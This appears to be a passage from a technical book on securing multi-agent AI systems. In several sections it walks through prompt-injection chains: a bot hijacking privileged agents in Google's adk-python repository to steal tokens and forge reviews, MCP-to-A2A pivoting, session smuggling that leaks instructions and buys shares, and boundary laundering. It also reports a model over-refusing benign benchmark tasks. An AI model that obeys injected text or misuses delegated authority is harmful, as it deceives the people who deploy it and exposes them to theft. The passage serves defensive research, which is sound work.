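Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a toolkit that many teams use to build agents. Google ran several agents to help manage adk-python, the public GitHub repository for the kit's Python version. Some responded to anything a member of the public posted. Others had more authority, and only trusted contributors were supposed to be able to start them, by posting a comment that began with a set phrase. In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) describes how an outsider could also start these more powerful agents.

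The public-facing agents posted their comments through adk-bot, a user account with collaborator status rather than one of the app or bot accounts that GitHub offers for automation. The privileged agents' workflows checked whether a trusted contributor had written the comment, and adk-bot counted as one. An outsider who got a public-facing agent to post the right phrase could therefore start a privileged agent.

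Lisichkin reported two attack paths to Google, on 2 and 5 June 2026. The first begins with a pull request, a proposed change to the code. A triage agent read new pull requests and could only look up their details, label them and comment on them. In his own copy of the set-up, Lisichkin hid an instruction in a pull request's description. The agent ignored his first attempts because its standing instructions told it to apply the project's contribution guidelines, but it complied when the request looked like part of that procedure. Part of its comment started a second agent, which took the rest as its prompt.

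The second agent's settings did not restrict which commands it could run, so the attacker could use the agent to steal its access token. The token allowed edits to issues and pull requests but not to code, and Lisichkin at first assumed it was fairly weak. He then found that an attacker could use it to rewrite other people's comments, submit approving reviews under the name of GitHub's automation account, dismiss requests for human review and change labels.

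An attacker could use these powers to fake an approval. They would submit a malicious change and wait for a contributor to ask for a review. An injection in a second pull request would then make it look as if someone had requested an automated review of the malicious change and it had passed. A maintainer would still have to merge the change.

Google declined to pay a reward for this report because it does not reward attacks that depend on deceiving a person, known as social engineering. It credited Lisichkin publicly and said it had hardened the repository. Google was right that a person still had to merge the attacker's code, but the forged reviews would have misled that person, so the merge was a weaker safeguard than usual.

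### The path that needed no maintainer

The weekend after Lisichkin's first discovery, Google added two more agents to the repository. One analyzed issues whenever an outsider opened or updated them. A trusted contributor could start the other with a comment, and it would write code to fix an issue and open a pull request.

The analysis agent also posted as adk-bot. An instruction hidden in a public issue could make the analysis agent post the comment that started the fixing agent, which would then read the same issue. An attacker could therefore run commands on the fixing agent's machine just by opening an issue, without a maintainer merging or approving anything.

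Google had tried to limit those commands with a filter that permitted only two programs and rejected commands containing certain special characters. The filter failed because a permitted program could start other programs, as OX Security found with other products' command lists, and because nothing checked the files the agent wrote. The permitted programs also ran with adk-bot's credentials, so an attacker could misuse the account without evading the filter.

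An attacker could have reached three credentials: adk-bot's long-lived personal access token, a Google API key and the key to a Google Cloud service account. It is less clear how much damage an attacker could have done with them. The workflow's settings included permission to change the repository's contents, but that permission applied to a token the workflow didn't use. The workflow's access to the repository depended instead on the scope of adk-bot's own token, which outsiders couldn't see, and Lisichkin did not establish that this token could change the main branch. Google confirmed that the service account could use Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, in a project dedicated to managing GitHub. It also rated the impact lower because code went through a further internal import and review before entering Google's codebase.

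Google had removed the affected workflows by 2 July, although Lisichkin noted that adk-bot's token still had broad permissions. Google confirmed on 21 July that it had fixed the issue. When Lisichkin published his account on 3 August, Google had not decided on a reward for the second report, so its judgment about social engineering covers only the first path.

In his post, Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent attacking another in a real production system. In *I'll just call you*, his poster for the security conference DEF CON 34, he calls it "one of the first". The poster's wording is safer, and "real" describes Google's set-up more than the attack. He demonstrated the first path in his own project, and neither the post nor the poster reports that a criminal completed either path. But other people were already trying injections on the repository's agents, and he sent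 Google a log of their attempts.

### Protocol pivoting

The agents in adk-python communicated through GitHub comments. In a system that uses both MCP and A2A, a similar attack can start in one protocol and finish in the other. Independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin calls this protocol pivoting. In his preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), he argues that the security models of MCP and A2A each assume the protocol operates alone, and he describes three ways to exploit the gap between the two protocols.

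One goes from MCP to A2A. Mohiuddin (as Syed, 2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, breaks it into four steps:

1. An injected instruction enters material that an agent processes.
2. The agent calls an MCP tool that acts on an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the trust placed in the first.
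4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

At the purchasing company, a supplier's email could lead the orchestrator to look up the delivery schedule and then ask Northway's agent to rent warehouse space in the company's name. The stock server would receive a valid token and Northway would receive a message from a known customer, so neither would have a reason to reject the request.

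An attack can also go from A2A to MCP. A hostile agent poses as a legitimate one and gets its victim to use MCP tools on its behalf. For example, a fake courier might persuade the orchestrator to change a supplier's record. In the third version, text that arrived through one protocol stays in the agent's context and affects what the agent does through the other.

Headlines about these attacks overstate the evidence for them. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five organisations fixed flaws Mohiuddin had found in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five were server-side request forgery flaws, in which a server fetches a caller-supplied address without checking where it leads. An attacker who can influence the agent can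 use the server to reach internal systems closed to the public internet.

Google's flaw is the best documented. NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) says that versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's MCP Toolbox followed redirects without checking the address they led to. Google rated the severity at 8.0 out of 10. Its fix added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and a guard against addresses that change after the check. According to Mohiuddin, one of JPMorgan's two tools for fetching documents accepted only approved domains, while the other fetched any address the caller supplied. Stanciuc reports that Mohiuddin also says five US federal MCP servers still have open findings.

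In May, Mohiuddin predicted that if the problem was structural, teams with no code or owner in common would all make the same mistake. The five fixes support that prediction, though the evidence would be easier to judge if we knew how many of the servers he examined were sound. But a request forgery flaw provides at most the second of his four steps, and none of the five cases shows an attack crossing from MCP to A2A.

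It is also disputable whether protocol pivoting is a new class of attack, and Mohiuddin's own descriptions differ. The May preprint calls it "a new attack class", while the June draft calls it a "lateral-movement pattern", meaning a way to get from one compromised system to others. The June draft also acknowledges earlier work on pivoting within MCP and leaves movement between protocols for further analysis.

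Others had described much of the idea of protocol pivoting by March. Schneider (2026), in *AI agents as attack pivots*, explained how attackers can use an agent's delegated authority to move between isolated systems without stealing credentials or opening new network connections. *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) analyzed weak points where a system translates between MCP and A2A. Protocol pivoting is probably best understood as the confused deputy problem in a system with two protocols. The name is still useful to a company that tests its MCP servers and A2A connections separately, because it draws attention to the agent that connects them.

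### Hijacked orchestrators

Triedman and colleagues demonstrated the underlying weakness in March 2025, before A2A existed. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, they tested attacks on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. They chose systems that could write and run code, worked with both local and online data, and needed little set-up.

The default AutoGen team has an orchestrator, an agent that reads files, one that browses the web, one that writes code and one that runs it. As in the purchasing system, the orchestrator connects agents that would be less dangerous on their own. A malicious web page can influence the browsing agent's report, and the orchestrator may then have the other agents write and run the attacker's code.

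As one comparison, the researchers directly requested a malicious action. A model that refuses such a request from a user may still comply when it seems to be the next step in another agent's task. The experiments used the frameworks' default settings and models from early 2025 or earlier, so they show how the attack works but provide little evidence of how often it would succeed today.

### Hostile agents in long A2A sessions

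A hostile agent can respond to what the other agent does next, which a poisoned web page can't do. In October 2025 Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it calls agent session smuggling. A client agent sends an ordinary request over A2A to a remote agent that is hostile. Before returning the answer, the remote agent sends further messages and adapts them to the client's replies. A2A allows this exchange because a remote agent may need to ask for missing details, such as a traveller's departure city.

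Unit 42 built two demonstrations with a financial assistant as the client and a hostile research assistant as the remote agent. In the first, the user looked at an investment portfolio and then asked for news about the AI market. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant, which responded with a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant's log has 17 entries between the original request and the final answer, and during that exchange the assistant gave away its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation.

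In the second demonstration, the research assistant delivered the news summary but also got the financial assistant to buy ten shares. This version assumes that the attacker already knows the client's tools, which the first attack could reveal. In both cases an ordinary user would probably have seen only the news summary, because chat programs tend to hide the messages between agents.

Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself and had not seen the attack in the wild, and two demonstrations are too few to tell how often it would work. Unit 42 argues that MCP does not allow attacks of this kind because MCP servers generally keep no history and do not use models. That is true of typical servers, but nothing prevents an attacker from putting a model behind an MCP server and linking one call to the next with an identifier like the shopping basket's.

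Unit 42 proposes storing a summary of the user's original request and ending the session if the remote agent's messages stray from it. This might have caught the share purchase, which had nothing to do with a news briefing. It would be less reliable against the first attack, because a research assistant could plausibly ask what the user invests in. Unit 42 also recommends signed agent cards, but notes that they don't help if an attacker has subverted a trusted agent.

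### What the receiver should check

Before the payments agent acts on the $400 request, the program that runs it should check five things. The table shows how each check applies to the false deposit.

| Check | What the payments program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the original request? | Dana, who may pay up to $5,000 | Pass |
| What task is it part of? | Getting a quote for a Friday collection, still open | Pass |
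| Does the task permit this action? | It permits questions to approved couriers | Fail |
| Did untrusted material influence it? | Yes, Northway's reply supplied the payee and the amount | Fail |
| Does it need more authority than the task has? | Yes, it spends money | Needs separate authorization |

The first two checks pass because Dana exists, has the authority and did ask for something. A system that only passed her name along the chain would therefore have paid the deposit.

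Ordinary software must supply these answers, not the orchestrator's model, because an injection could make the model write that Dana had approved a deposit. When Dana makes her request, before any agent reads outside text, the program around the orchestrator should create a record of her name, a task number and the permitted actions. The program then adds the source of each piece of text that enters the orchestrator's context and signs the record, so that no agent can change it unnoticed. Each sub-agent's program needs to do the same. If the mail agent's summary arrived labelled only "mail agent", the orchestrator's record would not show that a stranger wrote the email.

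Some evidence suggests that such records help. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Nandy (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents. Even with protective wording in their instructions, four of the six could be led outside their role at least once. Signing messages and tracking their provenance cut injections between agents by 91%. Giving each agent only the tools its role required eliminated privilege escalation. These measures, together with filters at the agents' boundaries and a monitor for unusual messages, reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

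That still lets through about one attempt in 24, which is a lot if an attacker can send emails for free. Nandy's figure for signing and provenance also combines two protections. Signing stops an impostor, but the sender was genuine in both the Google case and the false deposit, so any benefit there would have to come from provenance.

The payments program can't reject every request that outside text has influenced, or the company could never act on a quote. It can accept such a request if the action is within the task's limits, for example when the orchestrator asks the records agent to store Northway's price and label it as Northway's claim. It should stop when such a request needs more authority than the task started with.

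At that point the company needs a new authorization that no agent can supply. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 recommends asking the user through a separate channel, such as a push notification or a fixed part of the screen that no model writes to. Dana would see the amount, the account number and that the request came from Northway's message. She could call Northway on the number in its contract before deciding. Her approval should cover only this payment and expire soon afterwards, like the payments agent's token.

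In adk-python, the same checks would have traced the comment that started the fixing agent back past adk-bot to an outsider's issue. Outsiders have no right to start that agent, so the request would have needed a maintainer's approval. Giving adk-bot its own restricted account would have been simpler and would have closed both paths, as long as the privileged workflows did not accept that account.

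These checks would not have allowed the share purchase in Unit 42's second demonstration, because the request was for news. They would have done less to prevent the leak in the first, because the financial assistant's task included answering a partner's questions, and it did only that. Preventing that leak requires limits on what the assistant may reveal, such as the confidentiality labels in FIDES.

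A request can also pass every check and still lead an agent to hostile text. If a real maintainer had asked the fixing agent to deal with the malicious issue, the request would have been legitimate, but the agent would still have read the attacker's instructions. The commands it can run and the credentials it holds therefore need their own limits.

A company that receives a request from another company's agent often can't trace it to its origin. If Northway's agent asks to move the collection to Monday, the purchasing company can't see whether a Northway employee, another customer or an injected instruction prompted the message. Northway could attach a record of the request's origin, but the purchasing company would have to trust Northway that the record was complete. The purchasing company should therefore treat the whole request as Northway's and allow only what it has authorized Northway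 to do, such as propose a new time for a collection that Dana has already booked.

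## Keeping instructions and data apart between agents

A signed record can show the payments program that a stranger's text influenced a request, but the payments agent's model still reads that text. CaMeL prevents this within a single agent by having a privileged model plan the work without access to outside data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that running CaMeL on every agent doesn't make the whole system safe, and proposes an extension called multi-CaMeL to fix this.

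### A hierarchy of agents

In the systems they study, the agents form a tree. A parent agent calls a child agent as it would call a tool, and the child treats the parent as its user. They write such a system as M = (A, H, T), where A is the set of agents, H the set of parent–child pairs and T the set of tools. For the purchasing system:

- A = {orchestrator, mail agent, records agent, payments agent}
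- H = {(orchestrator, mail agent), (orchestrator, records agent), (orchestrator, payments agent)}
- T = the seven tools in the inventory, of which "ask courier" belongs to the orchestrator and two belong to each sub-agent

To write control-flow integrity in symbols, let u be the user's request, e the tool descriptions and other trusted material, and r the results that tools return. The plan P must depend on u and e alone:

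P = f(u, e)

The results can determine which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but they can't add a branch. The whole system has control-flow integrity if the same is true of all its tool calls together, where u is the human user's request.

For a child agent, however, u is whatever its parent wrote. If the parent's message contains part of r, the child's plan depends on r even though the child has followed its own rule.

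### The extra email

The researchers demonstrated this with three agents, all running GPT-5.2 under CaMeL. A database agent could query a company's records, a notification agent could send emails and Slack messages, and an orchestrator directed both. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing all the job applicants. Among the applications, the researchers had stored an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

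In plain English, the orchestrator's privileged model wrote this program:

1. Ask the database agent for the complete applicant information and call the reply "raw info".
2. Have the quarantined model summarize "raw info" and call the result "summary".
3. Ask the notification agent to send this summary to Julie via Slack, and paste in the text of "summary".

The first two steps are safe. The database agent's privileged model writes its query without seeing the rows, and the orchestrator's privileged model never sees the reply, so both write the same programs whether or not the hostile instruction is there.

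Data becomes an instruction at the third step. The interpreter pastes the summary, which still contains the attacker's text, into the request. The notification agent receives the request as a single piece of text from its "user", and its privileged model reads all of it. That model would normally write a program that sends one Slack message, but the attacker's text makes it add an email to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues named this failure "boundary laundering".

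CaMeL ran without any data-flow policies. A fixed list of approved recipients would have blocked this email, but a rule that relied on labels might not have. The notification agent had no record that the address came from the database, so it would have treated the address as coming from the user.

Before the practice was called laundering, *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* described sub-agents that report an attacker's requests as their own findings. In its 2025 tests, attacks through malicious web pages succeeded in 45–64% of attempts, averaged across models, even when the individual agents mostly resisted ordinary injections.

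### An attack that individual CaMeL does stop

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) attacked a similar trio of agents that had access controls but no CaMeL. The database had a public table of employees and a private one with their Social Security numbers, which the database agent could open only for privileged users. An attacker without that privilege plants an instruction in the public table. When a privileged user asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in, the database agent reads the instruction and fetches the Social Security numbers. Its reply then causes the orchestrator to have the notification agent email them to the attacker.

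The access controls never failed, since every query ran for a user who was allowed to make it. Over 3,000 runs per model, GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once in every 4 to 9 queries, depending on the database's size and whether the attacker knew its layout. GPT-4.1 leaked them once in every 17 to 56 queries, and Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked them.

Sonnet 4 did much worse in a mixed team. When it ran the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the sub-agents, the attack succeeded once in 6 to 16 queries. The weaker model had paraphrased the instruction, so it no longer looked like an attack when it reached the orchestrator. A company therefore can't rely on a stronger orchestrator to catch malicious instructions that weaker sub-agents pass along.

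Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated the attack with CaMeL on every agent. It failed in all five trials, and the system still answered every ordinary question correctly. Five trials are few, but the mechanism explains the result. The attack works only if the database agent adds a query after reading the public table, and with CaMeL the agent's program is already fixed by then. The job-applicant attack instead influences another agent's plan before that agent has written it, and leaves the database agent's plan unchanged.

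### Why individual protection does not compose

Peters-Gill and colleagues go further and argue that the problem affects almost every system of this kind. They claim that a system with at least two agents, and at least one tool whose results are untrusted, lacks control-flow integrity even if every agent has it. The proof relies on what they call an expressivity assumption, which has two parts:

- (i) For any agent and any of its tools, some request leads the agent to call the tool and return the result.
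- (ii) For any two of an agent's tools, and any input to the first, some request leads the agent to call the first with that input and then call the second with values that depend on the first one's result. Child agents count as tools here, and the two tools can be the same one.

Let Aᵢ be the agent with the untrusted tool. Since the agents form a tree and there is more than one, Aᵢ must have a child or a parent.

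**Case 1: Aᵢ has a child, Aⱼ.** By part (ii), some request leads Aᵢ to call the untrusted tool and then send Aⱼ a message that depends on the result. Aⱼ's plan now depends on untrusted data. The false $400 deposit worked this way. The orchestrator asked Northway's agent for a quote and passed the reply to the payments agent.

**Case 2: Aᵢ has a parent, Aⱼ.** By part (i), some message q leads Aᵢ to call the untrusted tool and return the result to Aⱼ. By part (ii), with Aᵢ as both of the tools, some request leads Aⱼ to send q to Aᵢ and then send Aᵢ a second message that depends on the reply. Aᵢ's second plan therefore depends on untrusted data. For example, Dana might ask the orchestrator to read and answer a supplier's latest email. The mail agent fetches the email, and the orchestrator quotes from it when asking the mail agent to reply. The mail agent's privileged model then reads text that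 CaMeL hid from it when the email was fetched.

The proof shows only that some request can cause the failure. A company whose users can make only a few fixed requests could check each one, but most companies want agents that accept any request. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security. They note that a system can become unsafe even when every exchange between its agents is valid, if a summary or delegation leaves out information about origin or authority that a later decision needs.

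### Systems with narrow interfaces

The proof matters much less when agents don't exchange free text. Suppose the payments agent accepts only a supplier number and an amount. An email can still influence both values, so part (ii) of the assumption holds. But neither value can contain an instruction, and if the payments agent runs a fixed program on them, an attacker can at most make it take a branch the company has already written.

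*Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach. One agent read the untrusted text and could pass only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list to the agent that took actions.

| Agent | What crosses to the acting agent | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
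|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores for each product review | 31.7% → 0.0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Meeting scheduling | Time slots | 63.0% → 0.0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | A file number and line numbers | 94.3% → 0.0% | 49.7% → 14.6% |

The bug-fixing agent did badly because it had the bug's location but not the description of what was wrong. *APPA* (2026) applies a similar restriction only when an agent needs it. The agent starts a temporary copy of itself to read untrusted material, and the copy can return results only in a fixed format.

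The purchasing company could use fixed forms for payments and stock changes, but its mail agent has to answer suppliers' questions in sentences. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that false data of the right type can still mislead an agent, as it can with FIDES's yes-or-no answers.

### How multi-CaMeL separates the two

Multi-CaMeL lets agents keep exchanging free text but splits each call from a parent agent to a child into two channels. The message channel holds the instruction, which the child's privileged model reads. The variables channel holds named values, which that model can't read. While running, the child's program can fetch a value by name and pass it to a tool or to the quarantined model.

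In the job-applicant example, the notification agent would receive an instruction to send the contents of "summary" to Julie on Slack, with the summary itself passed as a variable. The privileged model would write a program that sends one Slack message. Julie might see a strange sentence in the summary, but the program would not send an email.

The parent's model has instructions to put anything that came from a tool into the variables channel. Since the model may not follow them, the interpreter enforces the split by refusing any call whose message depends on a tool's output, which it can detect because CaMeL already tracks what each value depends on. This rule makes part (ii) of the proof's assumption false for messages, so untrusted data can no longer shape a child's plan.

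Marking the untrusted passages inside a single message would be weaker, because the child's privileged model would still read them. Deciding which passages should share a label is also hard, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains.

The interpreter's other new rule keeps labels attached to variables when they move between agents. If Northway's account number passes from the orchestrator to the payments agent, it arrives still marked as Northway's, and a policy that requires a trusted payee can block the payment. Control-flow integrity doesn't need this rule, but policies that cover the whole system do, and they also need the labels to be right. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) lists provenance and label accuracy as the main things that flow control between agents depends on. If the mail agent wrongly labels an email as trusted, every later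 agent inherits the mistake.

### What the experiments found

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a benchmark called MultiAgentDojo by dividing AgentDojo's tools among two to four sub-agents under an orchestrator. Without attacks, this hardly changed the difficulty, and the five models they tested averaged about 68% on both versions. Pairing every user task with every injection in the same simulated setting gave 949 attacked instances for each model and each level of protection:

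(40 × 14) + (16 × 9) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) = 949

They also used AssetOpsBench to measure task completion without attacks. In this benchmark, an orchestrator and four sub-agents answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which of a chiller's sensors might reveal an overheating compressor. They left out 29 of its 141 tasks because the data those tasks needed didn't exist.

Each cell in the table gives three percentages: without CaMeL, with individual CaMeL and with multi-CaMeL.

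| Model | Attacks that succeeded | AssetOpsBench tasks completed | MultiAgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 88.4 / 67.0 / 67.9 | 69.1 / 53.6 / 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 87.5 / 82.1 / 79.5 | 86.6 / 73.2 / 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 / 0.5 / 0.0 | 81.2 / 64.3 / 48.2 | 78.4 / 38.1 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 75.9 / 55.4 / 50.9 | 76.3 / 42.3 / 26.8 |
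| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 64.3 / 20.5 / 26.8 | 27.8 / 13.4 / 7.2 |
| Average | 12.9 / 0.2 / 0.0 | 79.5 / 57.9 / 54.7 | 67.6 / 44.1 / 35.5 |

Individual CaMeL cut the attack success rate on this benchmark to 0.2%, or about nine successes in 4,745 attempts. All of them were cases of boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them all. The proof is therefore a stronger argument for multi-CaMeL than the further 0.2-point reduction. But AgentDojo's injections come from its single-agent version, and an attacker who targeted the handoff would probably succeed more often.

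GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, even without any protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect only the attacks in the benchmark, not general robustness. They cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model.

The multi-CaMeL paper describes the drop in task completion from individual CaMeL to multi-CaMeL as modest. This is fair for AssetOpsBench, where the drop averaged 3.2 points, and for Fable 5 on both benchmarks. On MultiAgentDojo, however, the average drop was 8.7 points, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than a third of the tasks they could complete under individual CaMeL. For a company that has no protection yet, the more relevant figure is the total drop from no protection to multi-CaMeL, which was between 8 and 21 points for the two strongest models.

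Fable 5's figures on MultiAgentDojo are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 benign tasks. The researchers suspect that it was overcautious because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without protection and 84.4% under either form of CaMeL. The 52 probably include tasks that it refused in only some settings, since it completed more than 45 tasks in each setting.

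Most of the failures under CaMeL came from plans that lacked a step the data later made necessary. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes the same difficulty in long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent has to keep revising its approach.

In several AssetOpsBench runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the exact machine or dates requested and returned data for similar ones. The parent agent's program was already written, so it continued without detecting the substitution. Outside a benchmark, this kind of failure could make a purchasing system pay for the wrong size of filter.

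A completed task can also be less useful than it sounds. In one MultiAgentDojo task, the system must visit two people's websites and send them feedback. With Gemini 2.5 Pro under individual CaMeL, the orchestrator pasted a site's hostile text into its request to the Slack agent, which sent the attacker's link to a third person. In the multi-CaMeL example, the attack failed and the researchers describe the task as completed, but the orchestrator's model had written the feedback, including praise for the site's "clean design", before any agent opened the site.

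### Where the protection ends

The guarantee covers only trees, in which each agent has one parent. If two orchestrators share a mail agent, the company must decide whether the mail agent remembers one orchestrator's requests while it serves the other, because that memory may contain untrusted text. Agents that talk as equals or work from a shared store may have no clear parent whose messages count as instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest applying the same principle there, so that information never becomes more trusted just by moving between agents, but they haven't proved that a protocol can achieve this.

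A company also has to know in advance what its tools return, because CaMeL's privileged model must write code to handle a result before seeing it. An ordinary agent can work out the format by looking at the result. The researchers had to add return formats to every tool description. They consider this a modest, one-time job, but someone has to update the descriptions when a supplier changes its service. Like FIDES, multi-CaMeL trusts the descriptions, so it relies on the admission checks to keep out poisoned ones.

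Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter fails to label some of the information revealed when a program doesn't take a branch. Suppose a program sets a note to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a confidential price is under $50. If the price is $50 or more, the note stays "yes" and keeps its public label, even though it now reveals something about the price. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, so a message could depend on outside data without a label to show it. An outsider would probably find the flaw hard to exploit, because the privileged model would have to write such a program.

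Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents that offers a stronger guarantee, backed by computer-checked proofs. Roughly, changing the untrusted inputs cannot change what an observer sees, except for whether the program finishes. This rules out branch steering, which multi-CaMeL allows, although a program can make explicit exceptions. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies turned off.

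Multi-CaMeL also needs every agent to run it, and the purchasing company can't make Northway do so. If the orchestrator sends Northway a supplier's delivery note in a separate data field, Northway's agent may still paste the note into its own model's instructions. The company couldn't tell, because A2A keeps the other agent's workings hidden. Google's early specification calls this principle "opaque execution".

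The company can protect its own side by treating everything in Northway's replies as data and passing it on only as variables. *DelegateGuard* (2026) points out that an untrusted agent can declare any label, so the company should also discard Northway's labels and mark the replies as coming from Northway. Even then, a correctly signed price in the correct channel may be false. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) found that a compromised signer can supply false claims that satisfy the policy.

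## Coordinating agents that work at the same time

Checks on a handoff cover one request at a time. When several agents work at once, each request can be acceptable even though together they break a limit, and one hostile text can mislead several agents before anyone notices. Some teams of agents are already large. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites Moonshot's claim that its model Kimi K2.6 can direct up to 300 sub-agents through 4,000 coordinated steps.

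### A race for the daily limit

Suppose the purchasing company lets its agents spend a combined $5,000 a day, and they have already spent $3,000. The orchestrator starts three workers, each needing to buy $1,800 of parts for a different plant. Each worker's program looks up the day's total, adds $1,800 and gets $4,800, which is under the limit. All three then pay, and the total reaches $3,000 + 3 × $1,800 = $8,400.

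This is a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which simultaneous operations happen. No worker spent more than its own token permitted, and each check was correct when the program made it. But the total changed between the check and the payment. That gap may last milliseconds in ordinary software, but an agent can take minutes to read and plan.

The accounting system can close the gap by reserving the money in one indivisible step that adds $1,800 to the day's total only if the result is at most $5,000. The database completes this step for one worker before starting it for the next.

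| Request | Check now, pay later | Reserve in one step |
|---|---|---|
| First worker | Sees $3,000 spent, goes ahead | Total becomes $4,800, goes ahead |
| Second worker | Sees $3,000 spent, goes ahead | Would reach $6,600, refused |
| Third worker | Sees $3,000 spent, goes ahead | Would reach $6,600, refused |
| Total at the end | $8,400 | $4,800 |

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) measured a race like this using scripted transfers instead of live agents. In one test, 256 requests competed for a budget that could cover only 50. About 80 went through when the system checked the budget separately from making the transfer, and exactly 50 went through when it coordinated the two steps.

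Enforcing one limit does not protect the others. In a simulated purchasing system, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit enforced its own daily cost limit every time. But it checked team budgets and stock before the database changed, so on average about 13 of the 72 purchases it completed were no longer valid.

Reservations also help when a person has to approve a purchase. If Dana takes an hour to decide, other workers may use up the money before she approves it. In one of Peng's tests, rechecking the budget after approval invalidated every pending purchase, while reservations kept them all valid. But nobody else can use the reserved money while Dana decides. An injected instruction could make an agent reserve the whole day's budget and never spend it, so reservations should expire and each task should have its own cap.

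A reservation should not expire while the result of a payment is unknown. If the bank makes a payment but its reply gets lost, a worker that tries again pays twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes this danger for tool calls in general. The worker's program should first ask the bank whether the payment went through, which takes one extra call.

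Making the operation safe to repeat is safer still. The program gives each payment a unique number, and if the bank receives a second request with the same number, it returns the first result. Orders need unique numbers too, because repeating a request could otherwise create a second order. Setting a supplier's phone number is already safe to repeat, because doing it twice leaves the same phone number in the record.

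### Acting on old information

Agents can conflict over anything they have read, not just a single total such as a spending limit, because an agent's context keeps the old value after another agent changes the data. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a live computer cluster. One agent was repairing services that ran a faulty software version while another was making a test copy of one of those services. The copying agent read the faulty version before the repair, and the repairing agent had listed the services to repair before the copy existed. Both agents reported success, but the copy still ran the faulty version.

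The second agent's mistake was to rely on something the first was about to change. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have given the right result. The common precaution of giving each agent its own files to change would not have helped, because the two agents were already changing different things.

Lyu and colleagues compared several remedies on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, with ten trials of each pair.

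| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | Only 13% of trials ended correctly |
| Locks | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Restart after a conflict | 0.93× | 83% more tokens |
| Notify the affected agent | 1.4× | About 5% of trials ended incorrectly |

Locks make other agents wait until the agent using some data has finished with it. They worked badly because agents read widely at the start of a task, so each often waited for something the other had locked. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that locks caused similar trouble at the programming company Cursor, where they slowed twenty agents to the output of two or three, and agents sometimes failed to release them. Cursor found it simpler and more robust to let agents read freely and to reject a write if the data had changed since the agent read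 it.

CoAgent's own method, the last in the table, notifies an agent of changes and lets the model decide which steps to redo. Since nobody can undo an email or a payment, CoAgent holds these back until every agent earlier in a set order has finished. The method suits shared documents better than spending limits, because an injection could influence how the model decides whether a change matters.

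Much of the delay from locks comes from holding them while a model generates output. A check at the moment of writing causes far less delay. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks on a database by forcing a change between an agent's earlier check and its write. Without protection, 45.5% of all the test writes were unsafe. With a check built into the write, none were unsafe under the conditions the researchers had specified, and the typical write took less than a millisecond.

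The simplest check compares version numbers, so any edit to a record blocks the write. This check blocked 80% of actions when the change was harmless, such as a new audit note. A more precise check tests only the conditions specified for the action. For example, before a payment, the accounting system could confirm that the order is still open and the supplier's bank details have not changed. This check blocked no actions after harmless changes, but it missed all five hazards that its conditions did not cover. The purchasing company could use version checks for bank details, which rarely change, and specific conditions for records that change more often.

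The program, rather than the model, should also supply the version number. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model had written, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had read. Automatically tracking everything an agent has read is harder. The tracker in *S-Bus* (2026) could observe only 26.1% of reads in one workload.

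Locks are still useful for short operations if each lock covers only the data it needs to protect. In Peng's test with 10-millisecond operations, a single lock for the whole system allowed 52.7 operations a second, compared with 86.4 when each budget had its own lock.

### How hostile text spreads

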